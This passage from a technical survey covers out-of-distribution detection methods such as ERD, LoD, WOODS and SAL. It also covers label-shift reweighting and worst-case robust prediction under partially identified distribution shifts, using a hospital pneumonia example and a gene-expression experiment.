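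ERD also flags mildly corrupted pictures of known classes. Its average AUROC for these was 0.96 on CIFAR10 and 0.94 on CIFAR100, higher than for novel classes on either data set. It also separated CIFAR10 from CIFAR10v2, a later collection designed to match the original, with an AUROC of 0.76. ERD++ reached 0.91, while none of the other methods exceeded 0.64. The paper presents these results as successes on a difficult benchmark, but they are a warning for the hospital because they suggest that ERD would flag images from a new scanner more reliably than images of a new disease.

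Li, Lu and colleagues argue that detectors built on a classifier trained only on ID data measure how unsure the classifier is of the label, or how unusual the input's features are, rather than whether the input comes from a different distribution. A classifier may be unsure about a familiar photograph because it shows several objects, and a novel photograph may look exactly like a known class. To test feature-based detection, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn what separates dogs from cats. A standard feature-based detector then picked out dogs with an AUROC of 0.54.

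They extend the criticism to ordinary ensembles, whose members differ because limited data leave several models plausible. As ID data accumulate, the members converge, and the disagreement disappears even though novel inputs still exist. So a detector of this type can get worse as its training set grows.

Much of this objection doesn't apply to ERD. Its members disagree because they learned different false labels for the novel images in the batch, so their disagreement doesn't depend on a shortage of ID data. If the batch contains dogs, training also encourages the members to learn what separates dogs from cats. Li, Lu and colleagues end by calling for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. The ratio that Blanchard and colleagues derived for SSND ranks inputs in the same order as this probability. The remaining objection is that a different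 distribution may be harmless.

Choi and colleagues treat finding wrong predictions as a separate task, for which they lower the model's confidence on validation images that it misclassified instead of on the unlabelled batch. Other researchers use agreement between models to estimate a classifier's accuracy on a whole unlabelled data set. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten ways of making such estimates, including one based on agreement, across 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted data sets. Most worked well on artificial corruptions but failed on natural shifts, such as a change of camera location. The benchmark excludes methods that train additional models, so it doesn't show whether training models to disagree, as ERD does, would work better.

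### Later methods that learn from unlabelled data

Several newer methods use the same data as ERD, usually under the name "wild data". Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) introduced WOODS in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*. WOODS trains a detector to flag as much of the unlabelled data as possible while keeping false alarms on labelled ID data and the classifier's error below set limits. Blanchard and colleagues recommended a similar approach in 2010. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, credit WOODS with introducing the problem, although the first ERD preprint had already addressed it in 2020.

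Du and colleagues' own method, SAL, first picks out likely novelties from the unlabelled data and then trains a detector to tell them from the labelled set. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the first step computes a gradient for each unlabelled input and selects the inputs whose gradients project strongly onto the top singular vector. A theorem bounds the error rate of this selection.

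LoD is the method closest to ERD, although Geng and colleagues don't cite ERD. Like ERD, LoD gives the whole batch one false label and relies on the network learning that label sooner for novel inputs. Because the label is a new class, LoD needs only one network. It averages each batch image's loss over training and sorts the images into two clusters by that average. LoD treats the images with a low average loss as novel, because the network learned the false label easily for them.

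Averaging the loss over the whole run also removes the need for a precise stopping time. ERD has to stop early, so it misses some CIFAR10 novelties. LoD can keep training, because a known image still has a high average loss if the model learns its assigned label late. Detection improved slightly when Geng and colleagues extended training from 100 to 500 epochs, helped by using three labelled images for each unlabelled one in every training step.

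WOODS and SAL had mostly been tested on far OOD data, where nearly every method works. Geng and colleagues also compared them with LoD on held-out classes. With six random CIFAR10 classes as known, the other four as novel, and a batch that was half novel, AUROC was 0.97 for WOODS and SAL and 0.99 for LoD. Țifrea and colleagues had reported 0.94 for ERD and 0.97 for ERD++ on splits of the same kind. These figures don't establish a ranking, because they come from different networks and LoD's batch was large, with about 15,000 photographs of known classes.

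TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 novel classes, was much harder. LoD's AUROC was 0.92, SAL's 0.87 and WOODS's 0.81. With a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, LoD missed 46% of the novel ones.

Tests in real applications are often easier than the applications themselves. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applied WOODS to plant diseases and called the method's data requirements the most realistic of those it studied. But the novelties in the unlabelled data came from ImageNet-O, a general collection of photographs. Distinguishing these photographs from diseased leaves is a far OOD task, whereas a grower would need to detect a new disease on the same kind of leaf.

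## Predicting well when the shift is only partly known

When pneumonia becomes more common in winter, no single X-ray looks unfamiliar, so a novelty detector has nothing to flag. The hospital must still adapt its classifier to the new conditions to make good predictions for every patient. How well the classifier can adapt depends on how much the available data show about the shift.

### New class proportions

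Under label shift, labelled data from the old setting and unlabelled data from the new one are enough to adapt a classifier. Suppose old labelled X-rays show that a classifier outputs "pneumonia" for 90% of patients who have it and 10% of patients who don't. Label shift doesn't change what each class looks like, so these rates still hold in winter. If the classifier outputs "pneumonia" for 34% of winter patients, the share $\pi$ who actually have it satisfies $0.9\pi + 0.1(1-\pi) = 0.34$, so $\pi = 0.30$. If 10% of the training patients had pneumonia, the hospital should retrain with a weight of 3 on each pneumonia image (0.30/0.10) and 0.78 on every other image (0.70/0.90).

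With more classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations, $q = Cw$. Here $q_i$ is the share of new inputs that the classifier assigns to class $i$, $C_{ij}$ is the share of old inputs that belong to class $j$ and that the classifier assigns to class $i$, and $w_j$ is the weight for class $j$. An earlier method, black box shift learning, estimates $C$ and inverts it.

Inverting $C$ can greatly magnify sampling errors. With 100 winter patients, the 34% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Solving for $\pi$ divides this by 0.8, the difference between the classifier's two rates, so the estimate of 30% has a standard error of about 6 points. If the rates were 0.55 and 0.45, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error about 50 points, which would make the estimate useless.

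Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, limit this damage in two ways. They work with $\theta = w - 1$, which is zero when nothing has shifted, and estimate it by minimizing

$$\lVert \hat C\theta - \hat b \rVert_2 + \Delta\,\lVert\theta\rVert_2,$$

where $\hat b$ is the difference between the classifier's output frequencies on new and old data. The second term pulls the estimate towards "no shift", with a strength $\Delta$ that reflects the uncertainty about $C$. They then apply only a fraction $\lambda$ of the estimated shift, using weights $1 + \lambda\hat\theta$. In the pneumonia example, $\lambda = 0.5$ would give weights of 2 and 0.89.

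Their theorem bounds how much worse the retrained classifier is than the best one available. Besides the usual error from limited training data, the bound contains $(1-\lambda)\lVert\theta\rVert_2$, the error from ignoring part of a real shift, and $\lambda\epsilon_\theta$, the error from relying on a noisy estimate. More unlabelled data make $\epsilon_\theta$ smaller, which favours a larger $\lambda$. An experiment with 1,000 labelled handwritten digits, in which five of the ten classes were rare, followed this pattern. Training without weights worked best with very few unlabelled digits, partial weighting with between about 10 and 500, and full weighting with more than 1,000.

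Azizzadenesheli and colleagues' method beat plain inversion in every setting they tested, but they warn that a classifier trained without weights sometimes beat both. They also point out that if a network is large enough to fit every training label perfectly, weighting the examples may not change the final network.

The calculation gives a wrong estimate when a novel class appears. Suppose 5% of patients have ordinary pneumonia, 10% have the new virus, and the classifier outputs "pneumonia" for 80% of the virus cases. It then outputs "pneumonia" for 21% of all patients, and the formula gives 14% for ordinary pneumonia, nearly three times its true share. Retraining with this estimate would make the classifier even more likely to mistake the virus for ordinary pneumonia. No reweighting can make up for a missing class, so the hospital first needs a detector such as ERD.

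The mix of groups within a class can also change, and often nobody has recorded each example's group. If most pneumonia X-rays in the training set came from a portable scanner, the classifier may learn to recognize the scanner and miss pneumonia in other patients. In *Boosting subgroup performance without any group annotations*, Bardenhagen, Țifrea and Yang (2021) first train a classifier for a single epoch, so that it mostly learns such shortcuts. They treat the training examples it gets wrong as the neglected group and give them more weight when training a second classifier. Earlier methods of this kind still needed group labels to choose their settings. Bardenhagen and colleagues instead choose settings by accuracy on the guessed groups. They report that accuracy on the worst-performing group is similar to that of methods that use real group labels.

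### When the training data leave the effect of a shift open

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2024), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study a harder problem, in which the model may have to work in a new setting without any data from it. The training data come from several environments, such as hospitals, each with its own distribution. Suppose the task is to predict a patient's recovery time $Y$ from a list of measurements $X$, including heart rate. In environment $e$, the model is

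$$X_e = A_e + \eta, \qquad Y_e = \beta^{\star\top} X_e + \xi.$$

The shift $A_e$ differs between hospitals. The vector $\beta^\star$ contains the effect of each measurement on recovery time, $\eta$ is the ordinary variation between patients, and $\xi$ covers all other influences on recovery. Both $\beta^\star$ and the joint distribution of $\eta$ and $\xi$ are the same in every hospital.

Something nobody measured may make $\eta$ and $\xi$ correlated, which is called hidden confounding. Severe illness, for example, raises the heart rate and also delays recovery. Ordinary least squares will then give heart rate a positive weight in predicting recovery time, even if heart rate has no effect on it. This improves predictions as long as a fast heart rate is a sign of severe illness. But if a hospital gives every patient a drug that slows the heart, heart rates drop while the illnesses remain as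 severe as before, and least squares predicts recoveries that are too fast.

If one of the training hospitals uses the drug, the data are enough to separate the effect of heart rate from the confounding. The drug changes the average heart rate there but not the severity of illness, so any change in average recovery time must come from the effect of heart rate. Dividing the change in recovery time by the change in heart rate gives that effect. If no training hospital shifts heart rate, the data fit a large effect with little confounding just as well as no effect with a lot of confounding, and more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't help tell the two apart.

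A direction, meaning one measurement or a combination of several, is "seen" if the training environments shift along it. All directions perpendicular to the seen ones are unseen. With 15 measurements and six hospitals that each differ from a reference hospital only in their averages, at most six independent directions are seen. The data determine the part of $\beta^\star$ along the seen directions but not the rest. $\beta^\star$ is therefore only partially identifiable, meaning that the training data narrow it down to a set of values but not to a single one.

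### Robust risk and worst-case robust risk

The robust risk of a predictor is its expected error on the worst distribution in a given set. Here the set contains all shifts up to a certain size, which a matrix $M$ limits separately for each direction:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(\beta) = \sup_{\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,\preceq\, M} \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \beta^\top X)^2\big].$$

A shift $A$ changes the prediction error by $(\beta^\star - \beta)^\top A$. If $M$ allows shifts only in seen directions, the training data determine the relevant part of $\beta^\star$, so the robust risk can be calculated and minimized. The existing method anchor regression does this for environments with different averages. It penalizes the average error in each environment with weight $\gamma$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary least squares, and higher values protect against stronger shifts in the same directions. The method DRIG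 also uses differences in variance between environments.

If $M$ allows shifts in unseen directions, the robust risk depends on the unknown part of $\beta^\star$. Kostin and colleagues therefore take the highest robust risk over all parameters that fit the training data. They called this the identifiable robust risk in 2024 and renamed it the worst-case robust risk in a 2025 revision.

To calculate it, Kostin and colleagues split the permitted shifts into $M = \gamma M_{\text{seen}} + \gamma' RR^\top$. The columns of $R$ are the unseen directions in which the new environment may shift, and $\gamma'$ is the strength of those shifts. They also assume that the length of $\beta^\star$ is at most some constant $C$. If $\beta^S$ is the part of $\beta^\star$ that the data determine, the rest can have length at most $C_{\text{ker}} = \sqrt{C^2 - \lVert\beta^S\rVert^2}$. Their main theorem states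 that the worst-case robust risk is

$$\gamma'\big(C_{\text{ker}} + \lVert R^\top\beta\rVert\big)^2 + \gamma\,(\beta^S-\beta)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta^S-\beta) + R_0(\beta),$$

where $R_0$ is the predictor's error in the reference environment. The middle term is the cost of shifts in seen directions, which vanishes if $\beta$ matches $\beta^S$ there. The first term is the cost of shifts in unseen directions. It is a sum of two lengths because, in the worst case, the true effect points the opposite way from the predictor's weights.

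No choice of $\beta$ can make the first term smaller than $\gamma' C_{\text{ker}}^2$. Even the best possible predictor's worst-case error therefore grows at least linearly with the strength of unseen shifts, whereas for seen shifts it levels off. Once $\gamma'$ is above a threshold, the best predictor has $R^\top\beta = 0$, meaning it gives no weight to the unseen directions. The theorem guarantees this from

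$$\gamma'_{\text{th}} = \frac{(\kappa + 1)\,\lVert RR^\top \Sigma^S_{\eta,\xi}\rVert}{C_{\text{ker}}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of $\eta$ over all directions, and $\Sigma^S_{\eta,\xi}$ is the covariance between measurements and outcome that remains in the reference environment after subtracting the part that $\beta^S$ explains.

### An example with one unseen direction

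Suppose heart rate is the only measurement and no training hospital shifts it. Heart rate and recovery time both have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5, so a predictor with weight $b$ on heart rate has an error of $b^2 - b + 1$ without any shift. If $C_{\text{ker}} = 1$ and the shift strength is $g$, the worst-case robust risk is

$$g(1+|b|)^2 + b^2 - b + 1.$$

Least squares leaves out the first term and gives $b = 0.5$. The best weight is $(0.5 - g)/(1 + g)$ for $g$ up to $0.5$ and zero for stronger shifts.

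| Shift strength $g$ | Best weight $b$ | Risk of best predictor | Risk of least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.00 | 5.25 |

The choice of predictor hardly matters for weak shifts, but the risk of least squares grows 2.25 times as fast for strong ones. In this example, the best weight is already zero at 0.5, below the theorem's threshold of 1, so the threshold is sufficient but not always necessary.

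Kostin and colleagues call it "abstaining" when a predictor ignores unseen directions. The predictor still gives every patient a predicted recovery time, but no longer uses heart rate to do so. It doesn't flag patients with very unusual heart rates or refer anyone to a doctor. Even when the predictor abstains, the worst-case risk still rises by 1 for every unit increase in $g$.

This protection increases the error if the worst case doesn't occur. If heart rate has an effect of 0.5 and there is no confounding, least squares has an error of 0.75 however strong the shift is. The predictor that ignores heart rate has an error of $1 + 0.25g$, or 1.25 at $g = 1$. A hospital can't tell from the training data which of these situations it is in, so the choice depends on how harmful large errors are.

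Anchor regression doesn't help here, because it can only penalize errors along shifts that occur in training. More generally, Kostin and colleagues prove that it is close to optimal when unseen shifts are very weak, but that its worst-case risk usually grows faster than necessary when they are strong. If the new environment shifts only in unseen directions, anchor regression's risk grows at the same rate as that of least squares.

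They confirmed this in a simulation with 15 measurements and six shifted environments. When they added shifts in two unseen directions, every method's error rose linearly, but much more steeply for least squares and anchor regression. The new predictor's error stayed close to the theoretical minimum. The test favoured the new predictor, because the researchers chose the worst $\beta^\star$ that fitted the training data and gave the predictor the true strength of the unseen shifts.

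### A test on gene expression

The real-world experiment is more informative because the data may not follow the linear model. It uses measurements of gene activity in single human cells. In some cells, experimenters had used CRISPR interference to suppress one gene, which acts as a shift in that gene's activity.

Kostin and colleagues selected 28 genes that are always active in untreated cells and predicted each one's activity from the three other genes most strongly related to it. Each training set had 10,691 untreated cells and only 20 cells in which one of the three predictor genes was suppressed. In the test cells, either that same gene or one of the other two predictors was suppressed, and interventions not seen in training made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells. They also varied the strength of the shift by first testing only on the suppressed cells closest to the untreated average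 and then including more distant ones.

When the test data contained no unseen interventions, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. Once a third of the test cells came from unseen interventions, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and the worst-case robust predictor did better than all three. Its lead grew with the share of unseen interventions. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the earlier robust methods rose considerably.

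So a method that protects against known shifts can be worse than no protection when the shifts are new, possibly because anchor regression guards against known shifts by moving weight away from the seen direction and relying more on the others. The experiment is less informative about how to balance accuracy and caution for moderate shifts, because the researchers set the shift strength to 50 and $C_{\text{ker}}$ to 1, which probably makes the predictor ignore unseen directions almost entirely. The test is also small, with only three predictor genes per task.

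### What the user has to know beforehand

Without the bound $C$, the unknown effects could be arbitrarily large and the worst-case risk would be infinite. The user has to choose $C$ because it can't be determined from the data. In the heart-rate example, raising $C_{\text{ker}}$ from 1 to 2 halves the shift strength at which the best predictor stops using heart rate, from 0.5 to 0.25. If the chosen bound is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. The user also has to specify how strong the new shifts may be, and in which directions if they don't want protection against all of them.

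Kostin and colleagues name the linear model as their main limitation and leave classification to future work, so the results don't yet apply to a network that reads X-rays. The model also requires that shifts directly affect only the measurements, not the outcome or the hidden confounders. A hospital that admits sicker patients violates this requirement, and a predictor that ignores heart rate there would lose a useful sign of severity.

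*When Shift Happens* (2026) deals with changes of this kind and attributes two puzzling results to hidden confounding: ordinary training often matches or beats methods designed for distribution shift, and models predict better in new settings when they use all available variables, including ones that don't cause the outcome. Using all available variables is almost the opposite of the advice to ignore unseen directions. Which advice is right depends on whether the shift acts on the measurements or on the hidden cause behind them.

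Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, developed a similar framework at the same time as Kostin and colleagues. They require a causal diagram instead of a linear model and numerical limits. The diagram shows which variables influence which others, and which of these mechanisms may change in the new setting. From the diagram and the training data, they calculate an upper bound on a classifier's error in the new setting and search for the classifier with the lowest bound. The approach works for categorical outcomes and doesn't assume a particular form for the relationships, but the diagram has to be correct.

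One of their examples shows why using only the causes of an outcome isn't enough. A classifier that used the causes plus an unstable variable had error rates of 1% and 4% in the two training settings but 49% in the new one. A classifier that used only the causes had an error rate of 20% in all three settings. A third classifier used a single effect of the outcome, produced by a mechanism that didn't change, and had error rates of 3%, 5% and 4%.

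Newer work also improves protection against shifts that occur only rarely in the training data. Anchor regression averages over environments, so guarding against a rare, large shift requires a high penalty in every direction. In *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, Londschien (2026) instead averages over only the worst-affected environments. In his example, 90% of the data shift by 1 in one direction and 10% shift by 3 in another. Anchor regression needs $\gamma = 10$ to cover the rare shift, while the new method covers it with $\gamma = 1$. The new method still builds its set of possible shifts from those in the training data, so it doesn't protect against shifts in unseen directions.

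Kostin and colleagues suggest using their theory to decide which data to collect next. For any predictor, they can calculate which parameters compatible with the training data would cause the largest error. An experiment that shifts the measurements in the corresponding direction would reveal the effect that matters most. In the heart-rate example, that means collecting data from a hospital that uses the drug.
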